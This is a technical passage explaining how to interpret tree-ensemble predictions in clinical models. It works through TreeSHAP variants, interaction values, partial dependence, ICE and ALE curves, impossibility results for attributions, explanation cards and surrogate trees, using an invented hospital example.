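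The calculation so far visits every subset. The actual algorithm goes through the tree once and works out what each leaf contributes to all subsets at the same time. This is possible because each weight in the table is a product with one factor per input, as *QuadraSHAP* (2026) sets out. For the 0.70 leaf, age contributes a factor of 1 if known and 0.5 if unknown, and so does creatinine. The four weights in that column are therefore 0.5 × 0.5, 1 × 0.5, 0.5 × 1 and 1 × 1. On its way down, the algorithm only has to store two factors for each input on the path. Inputs not on the path can't affect the leaf's weight, so the algorithm skips them.

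The Shapley formula weights a subset by its size, so the algorithm keeps one running total per size. A path with six inputs has 64 subsets but only seven subset sizes. At each leaf, the algorithm removes each input from the totals separately to compute that input's contribution. With age removed, the 0.70 leaf has a weight of 0.5 if creatinine is unknown and 1 if it is known, or 0.75 on average. Knowing age raises age's factor by 0.5, so the leaf adds 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.2625 to age's attribution. The 0.30 leaf adds 0.0375 and the 0.10 leaf subtracts 0.05, for a total of 0.25, as before. If a path splits on the same input twice, the algorithm replaces the first entry with a combined one so that the input counts only once.

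Computing SHAP values from the structure of the trees takes O(TLD²) time, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and D is the greatest depth. The O means that the time grows at most in proportion to the expression. Direct calculation takes O(TLn2ⁿ), where n is the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues' kidney disease model had 2,300 trees with a maximum depth of 5, and so at most 32 leaves each. For that model, TLD² is about 1.8 million, while TLn2ⁿ has 108 digits.

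### Comparing the patient with one background patient at a time

Interventional TreeSHAP moves down a tree comparing the patient whose prediction needs explaining with one patient from the background data. If both would take the same branch at a split, the algorithm follows it. If they would take different branches, it follows both and records whose value led to each. When a later split uses an input that already separated them, the algorithm uses the value from the same patient as before on that path. Every leaf it reaches therefore belongs to a mixed patient, with some values from one patient and the rest from the other.

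Let V be the number of inputs on which the two parted on the way to a leaf, and U the number of those for which the path took our patient's value. The algorithm adds

leaf value × (U − 1)! (V − U)! / V!

to each input taken from our patient, and subtracts

leaf value × U! (V − U − 1)! / V!

from each input taken from the background patient. Comparing the invented patient with someone under 75 who has normal creatinine reaches all three leaves of Tree 1.

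| Leaf value | Age taken from | Creatinine taken from | Effect on age | Effect on creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Our patient | Our patient | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| 0.30 | Our patient | Background patient | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.10 | Background patient | Not used | −0.10 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The totals add up to 0.60, the difference between the two patients' predictions in Tree 1. If the background patient is older with normal creatinine, age receives 0 and creatinine 0.40. If the background patient is younger with raised creatinine, age receives 0.60 and creatinine 0. If the background patient has both factors, each receives 0. The averages over the four comparisons are 0.25 for age and 0.15 for creatinine, the same as the path-dependent values. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) proves in detail that this procedure produces exact Shapley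 values.

The running time is O(TRL), where R is the number of background patients. Lundberg and colleagues used 200, which makes TRL about 15 million for the kidney disease model, or eight times the figure for the path-dependent method. A larger background gives more precise averages but takes proportionally longer.

For a large cohort, interventional values can take far longer to compute than path-dependent ones. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, used a fraud dataset with 472,432 cases to explain and 118,108 background cases. The standard SHAP package computed the path-dependent values in 151 seconds, but they estimated that it would need ten days for the interventional ones. Their own algorithm computed the interventional values in 12 seconds, because it counts once how many background cases follow each pattern of branches instead of comparing every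 explained case with every background case. Even ten days is less than two seconds per case, so speed is a poor reason to avoid interventional values when explaining one patient.

### Two trees with the same predictions

The two forms of TreeSHAP gave the same values for Tree 1 because age and creatinine are independent in the invented data. When inputs are related, path-dependent values can depend on the order of a tree's splits. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* with two trees that compute the same function.

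Their example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each either negative or positive. The output is 2.03 if X₂ is negative, 1 if only X₂ is positive, and 2 if both are positive. Both inputs are negative in 33% of cases, only X₁ is positive in 1%, only X₂ in 27%, and both in 39%. The baseline is therefore 1.74. The first tree splits on X₂ at the top, and the second on X₁. For a case in which only X₂ is positive, so that the output is 1, their numbers give the following attributions.

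| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, first tree | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, second tree | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The ranking reverses between the trees for at least 27% of cases, although every prediction is the same. The reason is where each tree does its averaging. If we know only that X₁ is negative, the first tree starts with the split on X₂ and weights its branches by all cases, of which 34% have a negative X₂. The second tree first follows X₁ into its negative branch, where 55% of cases have a negative X₂. Interventional values depend only on the function and the background data, so they can't differ between the trees. (This requires the trees to agree on every combination of inputs. The versions of Tree 2 that split on urea and on creatinine agreed only for real patients.)

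A training algorithm could plausibly produce either tree, since their first splits score almost equally on the usual criteria. The example proves that path-dependent rankings can depend on an irrelevant detail of the model. But it uses single trees with carefully chosen numbers, so it doesn't show how often this happens in an ensemble of hundreds of trees.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP was originally meant to approximate conditional SHAP, which fills unknown inputs with values typical of similar patients. Filom and colleagues show that its values do not in general approach either the conditional or the interventional values, however much data we have. In the invented hospital, conditional SHAP gave urea 0.083 because urea always matches creatinine, but path-dependent TreeSHAP gives it 0 because neither tree splits on it. Lundberg and colleagues are right to call their algorithm exact, but the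 average it computes is defined by the tree's own splits. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) nevertheless describes the path-dependent form as the most widely used in practice, because it is fast.

### When the risk comes from a combination

With a patient who has neither factor as the baseline, the invented patient's attributions are 0.20 for age and 0.30 for creatinine. A simpler model that always adds 0.20 for age and 0.30 for raised creatinine would give the same attributions. A doctor looking at a bar chart of these attributions couldn't tell that, in the invented model, part of the risk arises only because this patient has both factors.

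SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for this purpose, separate that part. For inputs i and j, the interaction value is

Φᵢⱼ = Σ { |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / [2 (n − 1)!] } × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that contains neither i nor j. The second bracket measures how much more the two inputs add together than separately. For this comparison it is 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.20, and the formula assigns half to each input. Subtracting an input's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves its main effect, which goes on the diagonal of a matrix.

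| | Age | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Creatinine | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Each row adds up to the input's SHAP value. For the simpler model, the off-diagonal entries would be 0 and the main effects 0.20 and 0.30.

Interaction values depend on the background, just as ordinary attributions do. With all patients as the background, the joint effect is only the 0.05 found earlier. A patient with neither factor also gets a joint effect of +0.05. This patient's main effects are −0.10 and −0.15, which would lower the prediction from 0.30 to 0.05, and the interaction raises it to the correct 0.10. A positive interaction value therefore doesn't show that the patient has a dangerous combination of risk factors. Checking the patient's actual values, or using a background of patients without those risk factors, is safer.

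Calculating the interactions between pairs of inputs takes O(TnLD²) time with path-dependent TreeSHAP, n times as long as ordinary attributions. A model with 333 inputs has 55,278 pairs, so a display for clinicians can show only a few of them. Interactions can also involve more than two inputs. In *Beyond TreeSHAP*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues developed an algorithm for interactions of any size and applied it to a model of Californian house prices. For one house, most of latitude's apparent positive contribution to the predicted price came from its interaction with longitude, that is, from the exact location.

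### What the TreeExplainer paper found in medical data

Lundberg and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in 2019 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. Besides the 14,407 people in the mortality data, they studied 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease over 10,745 visits, and 147,000 hospital procedures. The kidney disease model predicted whether a patient would reach end-stage disease within four years, and the hospital model predicted how long a procedure would take.

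In the mortality model, the same systolic blood pressure, 180 mmHg, raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. The gap in predicted risk between men and women was largest at around age 60. In the kidney disease model, a high white blood cell count strengthened the effect of high blood urea nitrogen. The team suggested that inflammation might speed up the loss of kidney function, but the interaction values show only that the model used the two measurements together.

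The most practical result came from the hospital data, where the researchers used SHAP to explain the model's error instead of its prediction. As a test, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the attribution for room 6 changed sharply. The same method uncovered a real, previously unnoticed fault in the electronic records that affected the general anesthesia data. This is good evidence that attributions can help find faults in a model's data, because the researchers could check both problems against known facts about the records.

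They also asked 33 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to divide a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. In one version, fever and cough each added 2 points, and having both added another 6. The participants' consensus matched the Shapley values in all 12 scenarios. Splitting a joint effect evenly may well seem natural to most people, but these models were small enough for anyone to understand completely, and the study did not test whether clinicians can interpret attributions from a real ensemble.

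### Software defaults and what to report

Since version 0.47, the default setting of the SHAP library's TreeExplainer has been "auto", which computes interventional values if the analyst supplies background data and path-dependent values otherwise. Two hospitals could therefore run almost the same code on the same model and get different kinds of explanation. The previous default was "interventional", so readers need the version number to interpret "we used the default settings".

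The background can also be smaller than the analyst intended. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random patients, but the SHAP component that handles background data keeps at most 100 unless the analyst raises the limit. This component is described as sampling from larger datasets, but Nadel and Wettenstein report that the package uses only the first 100 rows. If the hospital sorted its file by admission date, those rows could all come from the same month. It is better to choose the background patients deliberately and save the list.

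By default, TreeExplainer uses the model's own output scale. For a scikit-learn random forest with a yes-or-no outcome, it returns values for both classes, so someone who picks the "no complication" class will see every sign reversed. TreeExplainer can explain a boosted model's probabilities only in the interventional setting, and those attributions are approximate because Lundberg and colleagues found no simple way to carry exact Shapley values through the conversion from log-odds.

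An optional "approximate" setting replaces SHAP with an older shortcut that adds inputs only in the order the tree splits on them. In Tree 1, it would give age and creatinine 0.20 each instead of 0.25 and 0.15.

Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and that studies should report those assumptions. A clinical paper that uses a tree ensemble could report most of them in one sentence, such as "We computed interventional TreeSHAP values with SHAP version 0.47, using 200 randomly chosen training patients as the background, on the log-odds scale for the outcome 'complication', with a baseline of −1.01." To let others reproduce the values exactly, the team would also have to share the trained model, the patient's inputs and the background patients' data, or give researchers controlled access if privacy rules prevent publication. A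 study that used Kernel or Permutation SHAP should also report the number of samples and the random seed.

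## Partial dependence, individual curves and the effect of changing one input

SHAP values show how one patient's prediction divides among the inputs. A doctor may want to know something more direct, such as what the model would predict if this patient's creatinine were normal. An analyst can address questions of this kind with partial dependence curves and ICE curves, which are made by changing one input, keeping the others as they are and running the model again.

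### The average curve and the patient's own curve

Friedman introduced the partial dependence curve in 2001, in the same paper as gradient boosting. Its height at a value x of the chosen input is

PD(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(x, other inputs of patient i),

where f is the model and the sum runs over all N patients in the data. To draw the curve for creatinine, the analyst picks a creatinine value, enters it for every patient regardless of the real one, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for a range of values gives the curve. The formula matches the standard adjustment for confounders in causal inference, but a causal reading needs further assumptions, as Zhao (2024) explains in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*.

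An ICE curve leaves out the averaging. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each patient:

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, other inputs of patient i).

To draw one patient's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, the analyst replaces the creatinine value in that patient's record with each alternative in turn and plots the predictions. The average of all the patients' ICE curves is the partial dependence curve. In the invented model, creatinine has only two values, so each curve has two points.

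| | Normal creatinine | Raised creatinine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, patients under 75 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ICE, patients 75 or over | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Partial dependence | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Changing everyone's creatinine from raised to normal lowers the average prediction by 0.30, but no patient's prediction falls by that amount. Our patient's prediction falls by 0.40, and a younger patient's by 0.20.

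Here the average at least has the right direction for everyone, but in one of Goldstein and colleagues' simulations it doesn't. They generated 1,000 cases in which an input X₂ raised the outcome by 5 per unit if a third input was zero or above and lowered it by 5 per unit otherwise, then fitted a boosted-tree model. The partial dependence curve for X₂ was almost flat, as if X₂ did not matter, while the ICE curves rose steeply for some cases and fell steeply for others.

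They found a similar pattern in data from a clinical trial for depression. The 156 patients had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine, and a tree ensemble predicted their symptom scores after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other inputs. Switching the treatment in the model made no difference to the predicted score on average, but it changed individual patients' predicted scores by between −3 and +3 points, a spread of almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better results with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried patients.

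A flexible model fitted to 156 people could produce such differences by chance. To check, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 datasets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, refitted the model to each, and hid the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. The real plot was clearly identifiable. This is decent evidence that the effect of treatment differs between patients, but it doesn't confirm any one patient's curve, which might change if the team retrained the model.

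ICE curves can be hard to read together because patients start from different levels of risk. A centred ICE plot subtracts each patient's prediction at a common starting value of the input, so all curves start at zero. If we centre the invented curves at normal creatinine, they end at 0.20 and 0.40, which makes the difference between younger and older patients easy to see.

### Three correct answers about creatinine

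We now have three numbers for the effect of creatinine in the same model. The partial dependence curve gives 0.30, the patient's ICE curve gives 0.40, and SHAP gives 0.175. They differ because they answer different questions:

- By how much does the average prediction fall if we set everyone's creatinine to normal instead of raised? (0.30)
- By how much does this patient's prediction fall if we set creatinine to normal? (0.40)
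- How much of the gap between this patient's prediction and the average prediction does SHAP assign to creatinine? (0.175)

The third number, 0.175, is smaller mainly because SHAP compares the patient with the whole background, and half of the background patients also have raised creatinine. Replacing the patient's raised value with a random background value therefore changes the input only half the time. The two increases that SHAP averages are half of 0.30 and half of 0.40, or 0.15 and 0.20, and their mean is 0.175.

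The SHAP value therefore depends on how common raised creatinine is, even if the model and the patient stay the same. The table repeats the calculation for three hospitals that use the invented model. In each hospital, half of the patients are 75 or over, and age and creatinine are independent.

| Share of patients with raised creatinine | SHAP value for creatinine | Fall in the average prediction | Fall in this patient's prediction |
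|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.315 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.035 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In the third hospital, the patient's raised creatinine is hardly unusual, so its bar in a waterfall plot almost disappears, even though the model responds to creatinine as strongly as before.

Doctors can easily mistake an attribution for the model's response to a change in an input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, point out that a SHAP explanation encourages a doctor to read each contribution as a guide to what would happen if someone acted on that input. But SHAP values describe the prediction for the patient as recorded, not how it would change if the patient's inputs changed. Padmanabhan and colleagues also advise against using SHAP to show the general relationship between a variable and predicted risk.

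### Why the curves have steps

A tree's prediction changes only when an input crosses one of its cut-offs. Suppose the model receives the measured creatinine level instead of a yes-or-no input, and Tree 1 splits at 1.3 mg/dL and Tree 2 at 1.5. The ICE curve for our patient, who is over 75, then has two steps.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
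| Above 1.3, up to 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Above 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The prediction stays at 0.60 if the patient's creatinine falls from 2.8 to 1.6, which most doctors would consider a large improvement, but drops to 0.40 if creatinine falls from 1.51 to 1.49. The training algorithm put a cut-off at 1.5 because that value separated the training patients well, not because kidney function changes abruptly there.

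An ensemble of several hundred trees has many more cut-offs than a single tree, and the steps in its curve are usually smaller. The curve may look smooth, but it is still flat between steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Günther and colleagues use this slope as an example of an explanation that reveals nothing useful about a tree. To learn how a tree ensemble responds to an input, we have to change the input by a specific amount, and the answer can depend heavily on that amount.

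Because a patient's ICE curve changes only at the cut-offs listed in the model file, an analyst can compute it exactly by making one prediction in each interval between neighbouring cut-offs. The kidney disease model that Lundberg and colleagues explained has 2,300 trees with at most 31 splits each, so one patient's exact curves for all 333 inputs would take fewer than 72,000 predictions.

### Patients who do not exist

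Like interventional SHAP, these curves can involve impossible patients. If we set our patient's creatinine to normal and leave urea raised, we get a combination that never occurs in the invented hospital.

Suppose again that Tree 2 splits on urea instead of creatinine. The predictions for real patients stay the same, but the curves for creatinine change.

| Change made to the inputs | Tree 2 uses creatinine | Tree 2 uses urea |
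|---|---|---|
| Everyone's creatinine to normal | Average falls by 0.30 | Average falls by 0.10 |
| Our patient's creatinine to normal | 0.60 to 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.40 |
| Our patient's creatinine and urea to normal | 0.60 to 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.20 |

The two answers in the second row differ because the two models make different predictions for a patient with normal creatinine and raised urea. A tree always gives a prediction, even outside the range of the data (an extrapolation), because its splits divide up all possible combinations of inputs. Even an impossible patient lands in some leaf and gets that leaf's value, which the algorithm learned from other patients. The last row avoids this extrapolation by changing the two related inputs together.

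Weaker relationships between inputs, which are more common in real data than exact matches, also cause trouble. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest to recognize diabetes in 332 Pima people, a Native American group, and drew ICE curves for the thickness of the skin fold at the back of the upper arm, a rough measure of body fat. The average predicted risk rose with skin thickness. The largest increases were mainly among younger people, and Goldstein and colleagues note that for them the effect of high thickness is an extrapolation. If a doctor showed such a curve to a slim young patient, the predictions at high thickness would be based on very few similar people in the training data.

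They suggest marking each patient's actual value on the curve with a dot. If no similar patient has a dot near some part of the curve, that part is an extrapolation. This check is simple and worth making routinely, but someone has to decide which patients count as similar.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) tested how far extrapolation can distort the average curve. The simulation had 200 cases with two nearly equal inputs, and the outcome was exactly X₁ + X₂². Apley fitted a tree with 100 leaves, about the best size by cross-validation. The true effect of X₁ is a straight line, but the partial dependence curve was much too high at low values of X₁. Computing the curve there required combining low values of X₁ with high values of X₂, where there were no data and the tree's predictions were far too high.

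One alternative is to average only over cases whose real X₁ is close to the chosen value. This avoids impossible cases, but it produced almost the same curve for both inputs, because cases with a high X₁ also have a high X₂. Conditional SHAP gave urea credit for creatinine's effect for the same reason.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's own proposal, accumulated local effects (ALE), keeps the changes small. For creatinine, the method works as follows:

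1. Divide the range of creatinine values into intervals with roughly equal numbers of patients.
2. For each patient in an interval, run the model twice, with creatinine at the upper end of the interval and at the lower end, and keep the other inputs as they are.
3. Average the differences between the two predictions within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, then shift the whole curve so that its average over the patients is zero.

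Before the final shift, the curve is

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, other inputs of patient i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other inputs of patient i) ],

where the outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains x, the inner sum runs over the nₖ patients in interval k, and zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the interval's ends.

A patient with a creatinine of 1.4 might get values of 1.35 and 1.45 but never 0.8, so the artificial patients stay close to real ones. Each difference compares two nearly identical versions of the same patient, which keeps the effect of urea out of the curve for creatinine. In Apley's simulation, the X₂² part of the outcome cancelled in every difference, and the ALE curves were close to the true effects of both inputs. ALE also needs only two predictions per patient, whereas a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50.

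ALE only partly solves this problem for a single patient, because it is still an average. In the invented model it gives creatinine an effect of 0.30, as partial dependence does, although our patient's prediction changes by 0.40. ALE also calculates the differences in each interval from a different group of patients. In a real hospital, the differences at the low end would come mostly from people with healthy kidneys, and those at the high end mostly from people with kidney disease. The total rise from one end to the other therefore need not match the change in any individual's prediction.

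Apley also defines ALE plots for pairs of inputs. A plot for age and creatinine would show the extra 0.20 when a patient has both. Apley warns against interpreting single-input effects on their own when interactions are strong.

A yes-or-no input is also difficult for ALE because it has no small steps. Zhao gives the version of ALE for such inputs, which switches the factor on for patients without it and averages the changes in their predictions. In the invented hospital, this turns patients with normal creatinine and urea into patients with raised creatinine and normal urea, a combination no patient there has. If Tree 2 uses urea, ALE gives an effect of 0.10, the same as partial dependence.

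For one patient, a short stretch of the ICE curve is usually more useful than an ALE curve. The analyst can restrict it to values that occur among similar patients and change closely related inputs together. This takes some clinical knowledge that the software doesn't supply, such as the fact that creatinine and urea both depend on the kidneys.

### Can an attribution reveal the response?

The SHAP value of 0.175 was at least positive, and lowering creatinine did lower the prediction. But a positive SHAP value does not always mean that reducing the input would reduce the predicted risk.

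In this example, three new models use only creatinine, divided into four bands with a quarter of patients in each. The patient is in band 3.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 (patient) | Band 4 | Average | Attribution | Effect of moving to band 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Model 2 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0 |
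| Model 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

Creatinine is the only input, so its attribution must be the whole difference between the prediction and the average, which is 0.10 in all three models. But moving the patient to the next band down lowers the prediction in the first model, leaves it unchanged in the second and raises it in the third. The third model has an odd shape, but the first two are plausible. A doctor could not tell from the attribution which of the three models the hospital uses.

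Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). It covers attribution methods that are complete (another term for locally accurate) and linear. Linear here means that in a model with a separate term for each input, each input gets the credit for its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

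The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class. Roughly, the class must contain functions made of straight pieces that can take different shapes near the patient and compensate for those differences further away. In the table, Model 3 has the same attribution as Model 1 because its lower value in band 4 offsets its higher value in band 2. Neural networks easily satisfy the assumption.

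A rule might use the attributions to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way near the patient, for instance whether its output rises with creatinine. The rule's sensitivity is its guaranteed chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is its guaranteed chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Under the theorem's assumptions, the two cannot add up to more than 1, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The sign of an attribution therefore doesn't guarantee the direction of the model's response, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly.

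These are worst-case guarantees over a whole class of models. They mean that a reader needs further knowledge about the model to infer its response from the attributions. The theorem doesn't imply that SHAP gives the wrong direction half the time for models people actually train, and the accompanying experiments used only neural networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. To learn what happens in band 2, we enter band 2 and read off the prediction. One extra prediction is enough to distinguish the three models in the table. The theorem doesn't apply to this approach, because each query uses the model's output at the value we are asking about, while an attribution combines outputs from the whole background into one number. An ICE curve is a series of these queries. Some of them may describe impossible patients,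 so the warnings about extrapolation still apply.

### Does the theorem apply to trees?

Tree ensembles are made of flat pieces rather than sloping ones, so they don't fit the theorem's assumptions exactly. Günther and colleagues give a counterpart for trees. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions for other patients that the patient's prediction alone would allow. They describe this very weak requirement as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

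Interventional SHAP provably fails to meet this standard for single trees of unlimited depth. A patient's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for real or artificial patients who share at least one exact value with this patient. If all inputs are continuous measurements, other real patients will almost never share one. A deep enough tree can therefore make any predictions for a finite group of other patients and still give this patient the same SHAP values. The same problem remains when SHAP values are computed for several patients instead of one.

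Interventional SHAP values become informative when the tree depth has a known limit, because they then rule out some possibilities. For example, a tree with three levels of splits has at most eight leaves, so it can't give every patient in a large group a separate prediction.

How much this reassures a hospital is debatable. Boosted models often use shallow trees, but the theorem concerns single trees, and writing an ensemble of 100 trees of depth 3 as one tree could take up to 300 levels. The proof of the negative result, in turn, doesn't cover inputs for which patients often share values, such as the many yes-or-no inputs in medical records. Günther and colleagues also accept that local explanations are useful for exploring data and finding errors in code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little damage. They are concerned about high-stakes uses in which people expect to rely on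 the explanation.

### Explanation cards

In 2026 several of the same researchers proposed a practical response in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. An explanation card accompanies an explanation with extra checks on the model and plain-language instructions on which conclusions the reader may draw. In the medical example, a doctor uses a model of heart disease, and the SHAP value for age of a 43-year-old patient is −0.22. The doctor might draw three conclusions:

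- Similar patients of about this age have similar SHAP values for age.
- The model would predict a higher risk if this patient were 53, because the SHAP value for age of a 53-year-old patient is zero.
- The predicted risk rises with age, because the SHAP values for age do.

The team trained several models on a public heart disease dataset and found a counterexample to each conclusion. In a random forest of 100 trees with unlimited depth, they compared one patient with the 50 most similar patients. Even among those of nearly the same age, some had positive SHAP values for age and others had negative ones, which contradicted the first conclusion. In a boosted model with 100 trees of depth 3, the SHAP values for age among a patient's neighbours looked stable and rose with age. But when the team increased the patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the prediction fell.

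This can happen because changing one input also changes the SHAP values of the others. The invented patient is a small example of this.

| Patient aged 75 or over | SHAP value for age | SHAP value for creatinine | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised creatinine | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.60 |
| Normal creatinine | 0.075 | −0.175 | 0.20 |

Creatinine's SHAP value falls by 0.35, but the prediction falls by 0.40. Age's SHAP value falls by the other 0.05, even though the patient's age is the same in both rows. The researchers suspect that the attribution for chest pain during exercise in the heart disease model depends on age in a similar way. That attribution varied between about 0.3 and 0.5 among neighbours with the symptom. The other attributions changed enough to outweigh the rise in age's own.

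This problem does not arise if a model only adds up a separate function of each input. Each input's SHAP value then depends on that input alone, and when the input changes, its SHAP value changes by exactly as much as the prediction. The team confirmed this with a boosted model whose trees had one split each, which cannot represent interactions. Most ensembles are not additive overall, but they may be nearly additive among similar patients, and the card includes a check for this.

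To make the card, the software finds the patient's 50 nearest neighbours and plots their SHAP values for age against their ages. It then computes each neighbour's ICE curve for age over the group's age range and shifts the curve up or down until it passes through that neighbour's point on the plot. Two dotted lines mark the highest and lowest values of the shifted curves at each age. If the lines are close together and follow the SHAP values, the plot is a fair guide to how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, it isn't, and the card includes a warning.

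In one favourable example, the group is men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressures between 112 and 160 and similar limits on the other inputs. The doctor reads on the card that the SHAP values "roughly reflect how age affects the prediction" within this group.

The cards clearly improve on a bare waterfall plot because the provider has to check the interpretation a doctor is likely to adopt. However, a group that spans 33 years of age is not a close neighbourhood, and changing age alone can still produce unlikely patients. The researchers have also left testing whether the cards reduce misreadings to future studies. The dotted lines consist of ICE curves, so the software can already draw the patient's own. If the doctor wants to know how this patient's prediction would change with age, that single curve answers the question without SHAP.

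## Surrogate trees and other simple stand-ins for the ensemble

An ICE curve shows how one patient's prediction changes as one input varies. A doctor may prefer a short rule that combines several inputs, such as "patients aged 75 or over with raised creatinine have a predicted risk of 0.60". A surrogate, a simple model trained to reproduce the ensemble's predictions, can provide such rules.

### Training a small tree on the ensemble's predictions

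A global surrogate imitates the ensemble over a whole population. Wongvibulsin, Wu and Zeger (2020), in *Improving Clinical Translation of Machine Learning Approaches Through Clinician-Tailored Visual Displays*, set out the usual steps:

1. Train the ensemble on patients' inputs and outcomes.
2. Obtain its predictions for patients outside the training data, for example by cross-validation.
3. Train a small tree on the same inputs, with the ensemble's predictions in place of the real outcomes.
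4. Measure the tree's fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the ensemble's.

The usual measure of fidelity is

R² = 1 − Σ (Sᵢ − Pᵢ)² / Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)²,

where Pᵢ is the ensemble's prediction for patient i, Sᵢ is the surrogate's, and P̄ is the ensemble's average prediction. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every prediction, and 0 means that it does no better than giving everyone the average. The patients' real outcomes do not appear in the formula, so a surrogate with an R² of 1 copies the ensemble's mistakes as well.

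For the invented model, a surrogate tree with one split can use either creatinine or age. Creatinine explains 64% of the variation in the model's predictions and age explains 29%, so the training algorithm splits on creatinine. Adding a second split, on age among patients with raised creatinine, increases the explained variation to 96%.

| Patient | Ensemble | Surrogate with one split | Surrogate with two splits |
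|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C only | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Both A and C | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| R² | | 0.64 | 0.96 |

To explain one prediction, we follow the patient's path down the surrogate and read it as a rule. For our patient, the one-split tree gives the rule "creatinine is raised, so the risk is 0.45". This risk is 0.15 lower than the ensemble's prediction, and the rule leaves out age, although the ensemble's prediction would halve if the patient were under 75. The two-split tree matches the ensemble's 0.60 for our patient, and its rule mentions both inputs. But for an 80-year-old with normal creatinine, it predicts 0.15 instead of the ensemble's 0.20, and its rule again leaves out age.

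### Average fidelity and one patient's prediction

A surrogate can have a higher R² than this mediocre 0.64 and still be less accurate for our patient. Suppose the hospital uses the same model, but only 2% of its patients are 75 or over. The creatinine split now explains 91% of the variation, yet it gives our patient 0.31 instead of the model's 0.60. The error for this patient has almost doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29. Only one patient in a hundred now has both risk factors, so errors for such patients hardly affect the average.

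High average fidelity therefore doesn't show that a surrogate explains an individual patient's prediction. A simple check is to print the ensemble's and the surrogate's predictions for that patient side by side. If the ensemble gives 0.60 and the surrogate gives 0.31, the surrogate's rule does not explain the ensemble's prediction, however high its R².

Published estimates of how closely surrogates match the original model vary widely in medicine. Wongvibulsin and colleagues trained a random forest on a registry of 382 heart patients, 75 of whom died suddenly or had an implanted defibrillator fire to stop a dangerous rhythm. Their surrogate tree had seven splits on five variables and explained 88% of the variation in the forest's predictions. A single split, on whether the patient had ever been hospitalized for heart failure, accounted for 67 of those 88 percentage points.

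In the study's table of patients, all 19 people with a heart failure hospitalization are among the 75 who had the outcome. The split may separate patients this cleanly partly because of how the registry recorded hospitalizations. The surrogate can't show whether this is the case, but it makes the forest's heavy dependence on one input easy to spot, which is probably the best use of a global surrogate.

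Elshawi, Al-Mallah and Sakr (2019), in *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension*, had much less success. Their random forest used 13 inputs to predict high blood pressure in 23,095 people who had taken a treadmill test. A surrogate tree with three levels of splits had an R² of about 0.3, and one with four levels about 0.4. Elshawi and colleagues conclude that neither approximates the forest well. Three levels allow eight leaves, as many as the sudden-death tree has, so we can learn little about a surrogate's fidelity from its size.

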